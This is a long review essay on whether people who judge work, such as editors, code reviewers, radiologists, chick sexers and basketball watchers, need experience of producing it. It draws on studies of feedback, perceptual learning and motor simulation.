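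Creators around the world sent in more than 150 videos (Lee, 2016). The forecasters were 339 circus professionals from 43 countries (177 creators, 120 managers and 42 people who did both jobs) and 150 laypeople. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, each forecaster watched ten videos drawn at random from a pool of 100 and predicted what percentage of the public would like each act, share the video and go to see the performance. Berg then showed one video to each of 13,248 members of the public, which gave each act about 130 viewers. They rated their enjoyment on a seven-point scale and could share the video online. They could also give the performers some of a small cash bonus, a rough measure of whether an act would earn money.

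Creators predicted the reception of other people's acts better than managers or laypeople did. Managers did no better than laypeople, and on one measure they did worse, as Henrich Greve, the journal's editor, reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations*. People who worked as both creators and managers ranked between the two groups. Creators were better mostly at judging highly novel acts, some of which were among the biggest successes. Managers tended to undervalue these acts and prefer conventional ones.

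Creators lost this advantage when judging their own acts, because they overestimated how much the audience would like them. Greve adds that creators with a strong record of success judged acts especially badly, and attributes this to overconfidence. Producing a piece of work therefore seems to make people worse at judging it, even if producing work in general makes them better at judging their colleagues' work.

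Most of the managers had once been creators, so the study is relevant to people who stop producing. Lee reports Berg's conclusion that working as a creator may develop a person's taste and working as a manager may damage it. Berg's explanation is that people who generate ideas search widely for new combinations before assessing them, whereas managers go straight to assessing and so rely on what has worked before. But Berg did not measure the managers' accuracy before they were promoted, and the creators who became managers may have had more conventional taste to begin with. Managers who undervalue novel acts may also have raised their cutoff for novelty without losing sensitivity, the ability to tell good acts from bad.

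People who become managers may already differ from those who don't, so Berg's follow-up experiment assigned participants to roles at random. Some generated ideas for new products, while others described criteria for evaluating such ideas. Everyone then ranked the same four product ideas, which Berg had already tested on consumers. The best of the four was also highly novel, and participants who had generated ideas were significantly more likely to rank it first, according to Lee.

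This is the best evidence here that producing helps people judge, because people were randomly assigned to produce. A short exercise is unlikely to have taught them much about consumer products, so it probably changed what they paid attention to, or how open they were to something strange, rather than giving them a skill. The comparison also can't show whether generating ideas improved people's judgement or listing criteria made it worse. Because the best idea was novel, anything that made people keener on novelty would have raised their scores. A fairer test would include sets in which the novel idea was a poor one.

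If the effect is real, an easy remedy for reviewers would be to sketch a few ideas of their own before looking at anyone else's. They would not need to go back to full-time production. A single session can't show whether the benefit lasts beyond the next decision.

### Editors, merit and errors

Editors who do not write are probably the people most often cited in this debate, but the rating studies provide little evidence about them. Kaufman and colleagues name editors of literary journals among the people who could reasonably judge poems. The panel in the poetry study combined people known for publishing, criticising or teaching poetry, and the study's results don't separate those who wrote from those who didn't.

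There are many anecdotes, and most are about mistakes. Lee mentions that experts at first rejected *Harry Potter* and *Star Wars*. People know about these rejections because someone else later accepted the works. A manuscript that is never published has no readers, so nobody can count how often an editor was right to reject one. The anecdotes also don't show that an editor who wrote novels would have chosen better.

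An editor's work also includes both judging merit and detecting errors. Good editors may never agree on whether a novel deserves to be published, but if one notices that a character's eyes are blue in one chapter and brown in another, anyone can confirm it by turning back the pages. Research on AI-generated scientific ideas involves a similar distinction. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) calls evaluation the field's central bottleneck, partly because judgements of ideas are subjective and inconsistent. Tests in which an AI system must discover an equation avoid this problem because a program can check the equation exactly, but they cover only a narrow kind of discovery.

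Much of the work that people now review for AI systems raises both kinds of question. In a program, for example, whether a function returns the right total is a matter of fact, but whether the design is sensible is closer to a matter of taste. Ranking stories as professional writers would rank them is evidence of skill at judging merit, but someone with that skill could still be poor at finding errors. Kaufman and colleagues told their raters to ignore spelling and punctuation, so a rater who missed every such mistake in all 205 stories could still have matched the writers perfectly.

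## The feedback a reviewer needs in order to learn

An editor who overlooks a change in a character's eye colour will find out only if somebody complains. If nobody does, the editor has no reason to read the next manuscript differently. People who produce work themselves may learn of their mistakes more often, which could explain any advantage they have as judges.

### When experience makes a judge trustworthy

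Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in people's quick judgements. Gary Klein studied experts, such as fire commanders, who often pick a good course of action without comparing alternatives. They explored their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the situation contains regular cues to what is going on and the expert has had prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

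Their reasoning starts from the psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition. A person notices a cue in the situation, remembers something associated with it, and gets the answer from that memory. This works only if the cue actually goes with that answer, and people can learn the connection only by finding out how earlier cases ended. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The nurses had seen many sick babies, and they presumably learned from the tests which of their suspicions were right. Such practice can't teach anyone to predict the price of a single stock, because no reliable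 public cues exist.

Neither condition involves producing anything. Kahneman and Klein expect people to find any simple and valid cue, given enough experience and rapid feedback, unless the feedback is misleading. If so, a reviewer could learn to spot coding errors without writing code, provided the errors leave recognisable signs and the reviewer finds out which approved code was flawed. However, Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and reviewing also involves slow reasoning, such as working through a program line by line.

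A reviewer's confidence can't take the place of feedback. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. When people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time, according to Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*. More information can widen this gap, as it did in an experiment by Stuart Oskamp, described in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, in which people read a case study in stages. A reviewer who spends all afternoon on a document may likewise grow more confident of having found the errors without finding many more.

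### Professions with and without real expertise

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts partly because they had studied different professions. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, his review found real expertise among livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, accountants, test pilots, chess masters and physicists, among others. It found that experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly.

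Several of the successful professions, including grain inspectors and soil judges, assess things they do not make. Shanteau associated good performance with predictable outcomes, ample experience and good feedback. He also found that experts do better when the thing they are judging doesn't change in the meantime, which is encouraging for reviewers of finished work. But his comparison can't show how much feedback matters by itself, because grain is also easier to predict than people are.

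Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are expert at only some of their tasks. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid customer bills but much worse at noticing signs of fraud, which they rarely see. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. It can make people overconfident, since someone who is regularly proved right about common errors may assume they are equally good at finding rare ones.

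### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if people get plentiful, accurate feedback on their judgements, and wicked if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, illustrate a wicked environment with a New York doctor of the early twentieth century who was known for diagnosing typhoid very early. He felt patients' tongues before predicting the disease, and he was always right because his hands carried the infection from patient to patient.

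A milder form of this can happen when a reviewer objects to sound code and the programmer rewrites it to avoid an argument. The new version works, so the objection seems justified.

Feedback can also mislead because part of it is missing. Hogarth and colleagues compare the cases people learn from with the cases where they later apply the lessons. A manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never sees how those with low scores would have performed, so the manager can't learn from experience whether the test works. Collecting more cases may not help, because the same kind will be missing every time.

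In 1978 Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of this problem to explain why people have such confidence in fallible judgement. Their *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981) summarises the model, in which a person judges cases, acts on the judgements and sees the outcomes of only some cases. If most applicants for a job are good, most of the people hired will do well even if the manager chose them badly. Training them after hiring raises the success rate further. The manager takes these successes as proof of good judgement, and can become very confident without being able to tell good applicants from bad ones. The circus managers in Berg's study may have had a similar problem, if they saw how audiences received the acts they had booked but not the acts they had turned down.

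### What producers and reviewers find out

A programmer who makes a mistake often learns of it within seconds. The compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Halbherr's *Dynamical Feedback and Affordances-Constraints in Technology-Mediated Learning and Assessment* treats the compiler's messages as feedback for the programmer. Other mistakes make the program crash. A gymnast who misjudges a landing falls. In all these cases, the producer learns of the mistake without having suspected it.

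The feedback a reviewer gets depends on the reviewer's own decision. If the reviewer flags a flawed item, its author usually looks again and confirms the flaw. If the flagged item is sound, the author will often object. But when the reviewer approves an item, usually nothing happens, so the reviewer can't tell a correct approval from an error that nobody has noticed yet.

Imagine a reviewer who checks 1,000 items, of which 50 are flawed. The reviewer catches 30 of the flawed items and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound ones. Four of the 20 missed errors later come to light. Even if authors object to every false alarm, the reviewer gets a flattering picture:

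| | What happened | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 30 | 30 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 4 |
| Sound items wrongly flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Catch rate | 30/50 = 60% | 30/34 = 88% |
| Sensitivity (d') | about 1.5 | about 2.5 |

More generally, if $c$ is the true catch rate and $s$ is the share of missed errors that later surface, the catch rate that the reviewer sees is

$$\frac{c}{c+s(1-c)}$$

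This formula does not include the number of items, so after 100,000 items the reviewer would still see a catch rate of 88% and would probably be more certain of it.

A reviewer can overlook a decline in their own skill for the same reason. If their true catch rate fell from 60% to 40%, they would catch 20 errors and miss 30. If a fifth of the missed errors surfaced, as before, the reviewer would learn of six instead of four, and their apparent catch rate would still be 77%. They would be catching a third fewer errors, but few people would infer so large a decline from two extra complaints.

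The reviewer can't learn much from the success of approved items either. Of the 875 items the reviewer approves, 855 (about 98%) are sound. Someone who approved all 1,000 without reading them would be right 95% of the time.

The errors that surface are also unlikely to be a representative sample. Blatant errors tend to cause trouble soon, but subtle ones may never cause any, so the reviewer may get the least feedback on the errors that are hardest to see.

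An experiment suggests that people can still learn a good deal from such one-sided feedback. In *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012) gave some participants feedback after every decision and others only after positive decisions, such as hiring an applicant. People with full feedback did best, but after 300 trials the difference was small. When only 20% of cases called for a positive decision, people with one-sided feedback eventually made about as many positive decisions as the others, but took longer to reach that level.

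This result is some evidence that reviewers can learn on the job. However, the experiment mainly tested how people learn where to set their cutoff, and a reviewer also has to learn which signs separate flawed items from sound ones. Real flaws may also be rarer than one in five, and reviewers may wait months for feedback that can be wrong.

### Producers miss their own subtle errors too

Producers don't always get good feedback either. A program can run for years with a fault that appears only when two requests arrive at the same instant, and its author may think it correct the whole time. Larrick and Feiler point out that emergency doctors, who treat patients themselves, see only the immediate result. Later outcomes depend partly on treatment by others and on how the patient behaves, and the patients who come back are not typical.

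Producers can also fail to learn from fast feedback. In *Nudging Student Learning Strategies Using Formative Feedback in Automatically Graded Assessments*, Zamprogno, Holmes and Baniassad (2020) observed many programming students trying to "debug their solutions into existence". A student who keeps changing the code until an automatic grader accepts it may never understand what was wrong.

The producer's advantage is therefore greatest for errors that stop a program from working, and a reviewer could find many of those by running it. The producer may know no more than the reviewer about subtle errors, and may even be less likely to notice them, because the misunderstanding that caused an error can also make it look correct.

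Producers probably keep some advantage even here. When a hidden error surfaces, the author is more likely to trace its cause than the reviewer who approved the work months ago. An organisation could partly fix this by telling the reviewer about the error and its cause too. Producers can also experiment, for example by changing one line of a program and running it again. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Einhorn and Hogarth report Kenneth Hammond's argument that experiments are the most powerful way to learn how things are related, but usually the least feasible. In programming they are easy to run, and a reviewer with a working copy of the program can run them too, although changing other people's code to see what happens is already a small step towards producing.

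The producer's advantage therefore probably comes mostly from feedback, not producing. The evidence on Shanteau's grain inspectors and the neonatal nurses supports this view, and so does the poor record of professionals who make many judgements but seldom learn how they turned out. None of this evidence separates the effect of producing from the effect of feedback, though. If producers judged better than reviewers who had received equally good feedback, producing would have to contribute something beyond feedback.

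### Giving reviewers the missing answers

Hogarth and colleagues recommend deliberately creating kind environments. In experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, people watched a simulated chance process produce one outcome after another and then judged probabilities quite accurately in problems that people usually get wrong.

One way to give reviewers this feedback is to plant errors in their ordinary work and tell them soon after each decision whether they missed one. Another is to have them judge adjudicated cases, which are real items already known to be flawed or sound from an investigation, a later failure or a panel of experts. Training on X-rays with verified diagnoses is an example. With either method, reviewers learn about their misses as reliably as about their catches. The material must also include items verified as sound, so that reviewers learn about their false alarms.

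One alternative is to re-check work that the reviewer has approved, but this is slow when errors are rare. In the example above, 100 randomly chosen approved items would contain only about two errors, and someone better than the reviewer at finding errors would have to do the checking. Fifty seeded errors would give an estimate of the catch rate with a standard error of about seven percentage points.

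Re-checking also takes time away from new work. *Behavioral Decision Theory* describes a similar dilemma for a waiter who gives his best service to the customers he expects to tip well. Their good tips seem to prove him right, but his service may have caused them. He could find out by serving some of these customers badly and some of the others well, but if his predictions are accurate, the test will cost him money.

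Reviewers need feedback on particular cases, preferably soon after they review them. An annual catch rate might change little, since Kahneman stayed confident in his assessments even after statistics showed that they had failed. *Audit and feedback and clinical practice guideline adherence* compared six outpatient facilities run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Clinicians at the high-performing facilities more often received feedback that was timely, individual and non-punitive. Six facilities are too few to show that the feedback caused the difference, and following guidelines is not the same as finding errors. Still, reviewers who are punished for missing seeded errors could protect themselves by flagging more of everything, which is a good reason not to punish them.

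Adjudicated cases can include mistakes that nobody would think to plant, and an organisation can collect errors that any one reviewer would meet only once in a career. Larrick and Feiler recommend studying rare cases in detail for this reason, and compare this to pilots' practice in flight simulators. But adjudicators can also be wrong. All twelve raters in the EduPanel study accepted a mistake about DNA, so a panel of those raters would have passed it on to reviewers learning from its decisions.

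Adjudication is harder still when experts disagree about merit, as the safety researchers in *TASTE* did. A reviewer who trained on their verdicts might learn to predict their preferences, but would get no evidence about whether the preferred proposals led to better research.

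## Perceptual skill learned from many cases

Some people spend their careers judging things that nobody makes by skill, such as newly hatched chicks and X-rays of broken bones. If they judge well, they must have learned to do so in some way other than by producing these things.

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but obvious differences such as the rooster's comb appear only after about a month. In the late 1920s the Japanese discovered that a pinhead-sized bump inside the chick's rear opening differs between the sexes. A professional sexer exposes the bump and looks at it for about half a second, and can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy.

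For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five professional chick sexers. The sexers had learned by sorting live birds, which experts then checked. By their own estimates, they reached 95% accuracy after about ten weeks but needed two to six years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4%. Most of the later learning concerned very rare types of chick. Feedback was quick. When sexers disagreed about a bird, they cut it open to look at its sex organs. One hatchery in the 1960s paid one cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each error, so anyone less than about 97% accurate would have lost money working there.

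### What the chick sexers knew

*The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert chicken sexers say they have no idea how they decide in many cases. Biederman and Shiffrar still managed to put much of this seemingly tacit knowledge into words. They watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area on a set of photographs. The bump there was round in males and flat or pointed in females. They wrote this on one sheet, with sketches, that took about a minute to read.

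They then asked 36 students and faculty members with no experience to sort 18 photographs, half of which showed males. The novices averaged 60.5%. Those who read the sheet scored 84% on a second attempt, while a comparison group that tried again without it fell from 59% to 54%. The five professionals scored 72% on the same photographs. The sheet also changed which pictures the novices got wrong. The correlation between their accuracy and the professionals' across the pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

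The novices had not become better sexers than the professionals. The photographs showed mostly rare and difficult types, and professionals looking at a still picture couldn't use a technique they rely on, squeezing an ambiguous bump to see how its shape changes. In one photograph a female's bump looked round, and all five professionals got it wrong. The sheet also didn't cover how to handle the bird.

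Still, novices learned from a minute's reading a cue that the professionals had needed weeks of practice to learn. Someone had to look at many chicks to find that cue, but others can now learn it without doing the same. Some of what veteran reviewers notice may be just as easy to teach, if someone finds out where they look.

### How perceptual learning may work

Perceptual learning means getting better at telling things apart by sight or hearing through exposure to many cases. It often involves cues that people can't easily describe. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* (Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of telling men's faces from women's. People use the distances between features, the contrast around the eyes and lips, and many other cues. Each cue is unreliable alone, but together they let people answer quickly and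 usually correctly.

An older theory was that practice retunes the cells in the early visual areas of the brain, which respond to simple features. Each of these cells responds to only a small patch of the visual field, so the theory predicts that learning should stay confined to the trained patch, but it sometimes spreads to others. The changes researchers have measured in the early visual areas are also often too small to explain how much people improve.

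Chen and colleagues favour another explanation, which draws on work by Eleanor Gibson and by Petrov and colleagues. On this view, the early areas respond much as they did before, and later areas learn how much weight to give each response. If $x_i$ is the strength of one early response and $w_i$ is its weight, the later areas compute something like

$$y = f\left(\sum_i w_i x_i\right)$$

where $y$ is the impression that a fracture is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simple artificial network of this kind, feedback changes each weight by

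$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(t-y)\,x_i$$

Here $t$ is the right answer (1 for a fracture, 0 for none) and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. If the network gives a fractured hip a low score, $t-y$ is positive, so the weight of every feature present in that image rises. Over hundreds of images, features that appear more often with fractures gain weight, and features that appear equally often in healthy hips end up with little influence.

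In this model, learning requires cases and correct answers but no practice at producing work. It also requires features that the early areas already respond to, because a weight on a missing feature has no effect. The brain is more complicated than this. For instance, Chen and colleagues' novices kept improving during a test that gave them no feedback.

### Hip fractures in under an hour

Chen and colleagues recruited about 140 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Melbourne, who had never been taught to read an X-ray. The researchers showed them cropped hip X-rays from emergency patients. Surgeons had confirmed every fracture, and the healthy images showed the same patients' unbroken hips. Without being given any rules, participants pressed one key for a fracture and another for none. After a mistake, they saw the image again with arrows pointing to any fracture.

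Before training, novices were right 55.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. Groups then trained on different numbers of images, up to 640 images shown twice over two days, and took a test on new ones. For comparison, five radiologists averaging 8.5 years' experience and five residents (doctors training in radiology) averaging 1.2 years took a test drawn from the same pool.

The average novice never reached the residents' accuracy, even after 1,280 viewings. *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* (Marris, Perfors and colleagues, 2023), by a team that included some of the same researchers, found that the novices who trained longest averaged about 90% accuracy after only two sessions, compared with 94% for the experts.

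The best novices did better. Chen and colleagues looked separately at the top five in each group and projected that novices like these would match the residents after 1,037 images and the radiologists after 1,121, or about 52 minutes of training. They chose the five by their scores on the first half of the test and measured their accuracy on the second half, so that lucky guesses that put someone in the top five would not also inflate the group's score.

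The projection is less exact than it looks. The researchers estimated the figure of 1,121 images by drawing a straight line between groups that had seen 640 images and a group that had seen 1,280, and nobody trained on 1,121. The 52 minutes is 1,121 multiplied by the 2.77 seconds that novices spent on an average image, although the 1,280-image group had a night's sleep halfway through. Each top-five score also rests on only 200 answers, few enough that chance could move it by a couple of percentage points.

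Chen and colleagues justify comparing the best novices with average radiologists by arguing that radiologists are also a select group. But Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, point out that training programmes usually choose applicants by academic record, references and a short interview, none of which tests perception. The top five novices had already proved good at this exact task, so the comparison favours them. It shows that some people can learn the task very quickly, but not that everyone can.

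The task was also narrow. Participants looked for one kind of injury in one view of one joint, and the researchers had removed images with metal implants or tumours. A radiologist looking at the same X-ray in a hospital has to notice anything abnormal in it. Chen and colleagues expect only part of the skill to carry over to other bones. They add that their training covered forming a first impression of an image and searching it for abnormalities, but not deciding what an abnormality means, which requires knowledge of disease.

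Half of the images showed a fracture, a far higher share than most reviewers would see. Suppose a reader catches 90% of fractures and wrongly flags 10% of unbroken hips. The reader's flags would be right 90% of the time if half of the hips were broken, but only about a third of the time if one in twenty were, with no change in skill. People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

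Artificial networks generally learn faster from difficult examples, and Chen and colleagues predicted that people would too. In one experiment, they trained a group only on 62 images that earlier novices had often got wrong, showing each image four times. This group did clearly worse on the test than people who had seen 200 ordinary images once each. The researchers think the difficult images misrepresented what hips usually look like. Seeing far fewer different hips may also have mattered, although showing 320 images twice worked as well as showing 640 once. Either way, an organisation that trains reviewers on its most instructive failures should probably mix in plenty of ordinary work.

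### Harder tasks and missing feedback

Other experiments have had similar success with simple judgements. Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, trained novices over four sessions to tell which of two chest X-rays contained a tumour, and the improvement carried over to new images. DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, briefly trained 20 undergraduates on images of skin tissue. They could then tell normal from abnormal tissue better than chance after a half-second glimpse, an ability researchers had previously studied in medical experts.

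*Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers* (Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which pigeons, rewarded with food, learned to distinguish benign from malignant human breast tissue in medical images. The pigeons did this without understanding how cancer develops.

Finer judgements are harder to teach this way. Marris and colleagues asked 90 novices to grade the amount of fat in a liver from 1 to 7, using ultrasound images. Across 400 training cases with feedback, the novices improved by about 0.7 of a grade on average, mostly in the first of four sessions, but remained much less accurate than experts. There was no objective measure of the right grade, so the researchers used the average of five experts' grades and scored each expert against the other four. The experts' lead therefore shows only how well they agreed with each other.

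Explanations can speed up learning from cases. Waechter, Reading and colleagues (2019) followed medical students learning to recognise 14 heart rhythms from printed traces (*Quantifying the medical student learning curve for ECG rhythm strip interpretation*). After each mistake, the practice software showed the criteria for the right diagnosis beside those for the student's wrong one. The researchers estimate that an average student needed 34 practice cases and just under two hours to score 75% on an exam with new traces. The students also had lectures and chose how much to practise, so the estimate may partly reflect which students practised most.

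Practice without feedback has more mixed results. Richter, Scheiter and colleagues (2020), in *How massed practice improves visual expertise in reading panoramic radiographs*, tested 55 dental students before and after a week in which each student diagnosed 100 X-rays without correction from a teacher. In the outer parts of the test images, where problems are less common, the students went from finding about two of the 17 abnormalities to about eight, but their false alarms rose from one to six. Nearly half of their roughly eleven extra marks were therefore wrong. They had learned to look at the edges of the picture, but it is unclear how much better they had become at recognising what they saw there. They kept their gains, with results no different at the end of the semester.

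### Mammography and the number of cases read

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer read thousands of similar images a year, and cancer registries later reveal many of their misses. In medical papers, "sensitivity" is the share of cancers caught and "specificity" is the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, so a specificity of 66% means a false-alarm rate of 34%.

*Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (Molins, Macià and colleagues, 2008) tested 28 Spanish radiologists on the same 200 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer. The 21 radiologists who read mammograms routinely caught 85% of the cancers, and the seven who did not caught 84%. But the routine readers correctly cleared 66% of the healthy cases, compared with 56% for the others. This gives a d' of about 1.45 for the routine readers and 1.15 for the others. The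 false-alarm rates are high partly because the researchers deliberately included many healthy women whom the screening programme had wrongly recalled for more tests.

In this group, readers who practiced regularly seem to have been better at knowing what not to flag. A reader who has seen few healthy breasts may find many of them suspicious. However, some of the seven were still in training, so the gap may reflect their education as well as their lack of practice. The comparison also can't show whether skill fades without use. Researchers have studied that more directly in doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI.

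Among the routine readers, those who read more than 5,000 mammograms a year did no better than those who read fewer. *Cross-Atlantic differences in reading the same breast screening cases* reports the same for 16 American radiologists, also divided at 5,000 a year. These samples are small, but Diana Buist and colleagues found similar results in a 2011 study of 120 American radiologists who had read 783,965 screening mammograms. Those who read more had fewer false alarms and missed no more cancers, according to the Group Health Research Institute, where Buist worked. False-alarm rates were lowest among those who read between 1,500 and 4,000 mammograms a year, but radiologists with similar volumes still differed widely, according to Health Imaging's *Radiology*. The average catch rate was 85.2% and the false-alarm rate 9.1%.

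A Norwegian study of 121 radiologists and 2.3 million examinations, by Hoff and colleagues, put the best range higher, at 4,000 to 10,000 examinations a year, according to AuntMinnieEurope. Norway screens differently from the United States: two radiologists read each examination and discuss any that either flags. American rules at the time of Buist's study required only 960 mammograms in two years, well below either range.

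All of these studies compare radiologists who already had different workloads. Reading more may make people better, but hospitals may also give more screening work to those who are good at it.

### Following up one's own alarms

A woman recalled after screening needs further examination, and a radiologist who examines the women they recall finds out whether their suspicion was justified. *Effect of Radiologists' Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance* (Buist, Anderson, Smith and co-workers, 2014) tested whether this feedback is associated with better screening. The study used 651,671 mammograms read by 96 radiologists and compared each radiologist's follow-up work in one year with their screening results in the next. The last column below is calculated from the study's average rates.

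| Own recalled cases followed up per year | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 81.1% | 6.7% | 3.1 | 2.38 |
| 26 to 50 | 84.6% | 8.6% | 4.0 | 2.39 |
| More than 50 | 87.0% | 10.3% | 4.5 | 2.39 |

Buist and colleagues conclude that radiologists may improve by following up their own cases, and suggest arranging for everyone to follow up at least 50 a year. Radiologists who followed up that many found more cancers, but they also recalled about 25 women for each cancer found, compared with 17 among those who followed up least. The two groups' d' values are nearly identical, so on these averages the radiologists who followed up more cases were no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but had a lower cutoff for recalling someone.

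A lower cutoff may be worth having, since a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary test. But follow-up work may not have caused the lower cutoff. Radiologists who recall many women have more recalled cases to follow up, and they will probably recall many women the next year too. Only an experiment that assigned follow-up work at random could settle this, and Buist and colleagues say their study was not a trial.

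Molins and colleagues found the opposite. Routine readers who followed up their recalled cases raised fewer false alarms, with odds of passing a healthy case 1.37 times as high as those of readers who didn't. This fits the idea that people learn from being shown that their suspicions were wrong. But only three of the 21 routine readers had no follow-up, so the result depends heavily on those three.

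Most radiologists interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* thought that learning the outcomes of past cases may matter as much as the number of cases read.

### Errors of a kind nobody has seen before

Chick sexing and the hip experiments refute the strongest claim, that nobody can learn to judge things without practice at producing them. They can't show whether such practice would help, because no one can practise making a chick or a fracture. The learners in both cases also have two advantages that a reviewer of programs or arguments often lacks.

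The first is a fixed set of answers. A chick is male or female, and each of the heart traces showed one of 14 rhythms. The second is that the correct answer eventually becomes known, through surgery, a biopsy or dissection of the bird. A program can also fail visibly, but people may never discover that an argument in a report was unsound.

Perceptual learning depends on cues that recur, and in a hatchery even rare cues recur often. One unusual pair of male types accounts for 0.58% of males, so a sexer who handles a million birds a year sees nearly 3,000 males of these types. A programmer may see a particular security flaw only once in a career. Reviewers could plausibly learn to spot familiar mistakes, such as forgetting that a list might be empty, the way novices learned to spot fractures. Other errors can't be recognized by appearance, because the same line of code is right in one program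 and wrong in another.

Skill at spotting one kind of thing also doesn't make people better at searching in general. Waite and colleagues describe experiments in which radiologists were no better than laypeople at finding Waldo, the children's book character who hides in crowds. Similarly, a reviewer who has seen thousands of familiar errors may struggle to spot a new kind. With no earlier cases to go by, the reviewer has to work out what the program or argument is supposed to do and where it fails, and experience of producing such work might help.

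## Motor experience and the accuracy of people who judge movement

Some gymnastics judges have performed the skills they score and others have only watched them, so researchers can compare the two groups, which they can't do in hatcheries or X-ray departments. Researchers also have a theory of why the judges who have performed the skills should judge better.

### Motor simulation

When people watch someone move, parts of their own brain that control movement become active, as if they were preparing to do the same. Motor simulation means covertly running the motor plan one would use to perform a movement while watching someone else perform it. After the discovery of mirror neurons, Rizzolatti and colleagues proposed the best-known version of the theory that people understand movements by simulating them. These neurons are active both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another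 perform it. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) summarises the theory as the claim that the observer's brain translates the movement into motor commands, and that the observer understands the movement by knowing what those commands do. The motor theory of speech perception makes a similar claim about listening.

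If people understand movement by mentally simulating it, performers should have an advantage as judges. Someone who has done hundreds of handsprings can compare a gymnast's movement with what their own body would do, and might notice that the hips opened too early before a bad landing makes the error obvious. A person who has never done a handspring lacks an accurate motor plan for that comparison.

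Conclusive evidence for motor simulation could show that producing work sometimes teaches a judge something that watching can't. It wouldn't show that code reviewers have to write code, because the theory is about bodily movement, and a person checking a program or a set of accounts isn't watching anyone move.

### Learning a movement without seeing it

Performers have usually also watched a lot of performances, often including their own on video. Casile and Giese (2006), in *Nonvisual motor training influences biological motion perception*, separated motor experience from visual experience by teaching blindfolded people a new movement with only spoken instructions and touch to guide them.

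The movement was an awkward arm swing. In ordinary walking, each arm swings half a cycle (180°) out of step with the leg on the same side. Raab and Araújo (2019), in *Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations*, report that the learners practised a difference of 270° instead. Before and after the training, the learners had to recognise different ways of walking in point-light displays, which reduce a moving person to a few dots at the joints.

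The learners became better at recognising the movement they had practised, but not the others. Familiarity with the test can't explain this, because it would have helped with every movement. Those who performed the movement most accurately also recognised it best afterwards. That correlation is weaker evidence than the improvement, since people with a good sense of rhythm might do well at both.

This is good evidence that producing a movement can improve how people see it. But the learners had to recognise a movement, not judge whether someone had performed it well. The experiment also didn't compare an hour of blindfolded practice with an hour of watching, so it can't show which trains judges better.

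### Predicting free throws and serves

In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues compared ten professional players with ten "expert watchers" (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten students who had never played. The players trained for about seven hours a week, and the watchers observed basketball for about eight.

Everyone saw films of free throws that stopped at one of ten points, from 0.43 to 1.62 seconds after the start. At the latest point, the ball was very close to the basket. Everyone answered "in", "out" or "I don't know". The last column below is calculated from the study's averages.

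| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right when they committed themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 67% | 4% | 30% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 44% | 17% | 39% | 72% |
| Students | 40% | 10% | 49% | 80% |

The coaches and journalists, who had an average of 17 years' experience with basketball, were more willing than the students to commit to an answer but were right hardly more often. Part of the reason may be that they guessed more on the shortest clips, which were the hardest. Even so, their experience had apparently increased their confidence more than their skill at this task.

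The players were ahead mainly before the ball left the shooter's hand, at 0.78 seconds, which suggests that they were reading the shooter's body. In a second experiment, Aglioti and colleagues used magnetic pulses to the brain to measure how ready a muscle that moves the little finger was to contract. In the players, this muscle responded more strongly to shots that would miss than to those that would go in, but only in clips that stopped as the ball left the hand. At that moment, the angle of the shooter's little finger was the only measured joint angle that still differed between misses and successful shots. The watchers' muscles also responded more to basketball than to football, but they responded no differently to misses and successful shots.

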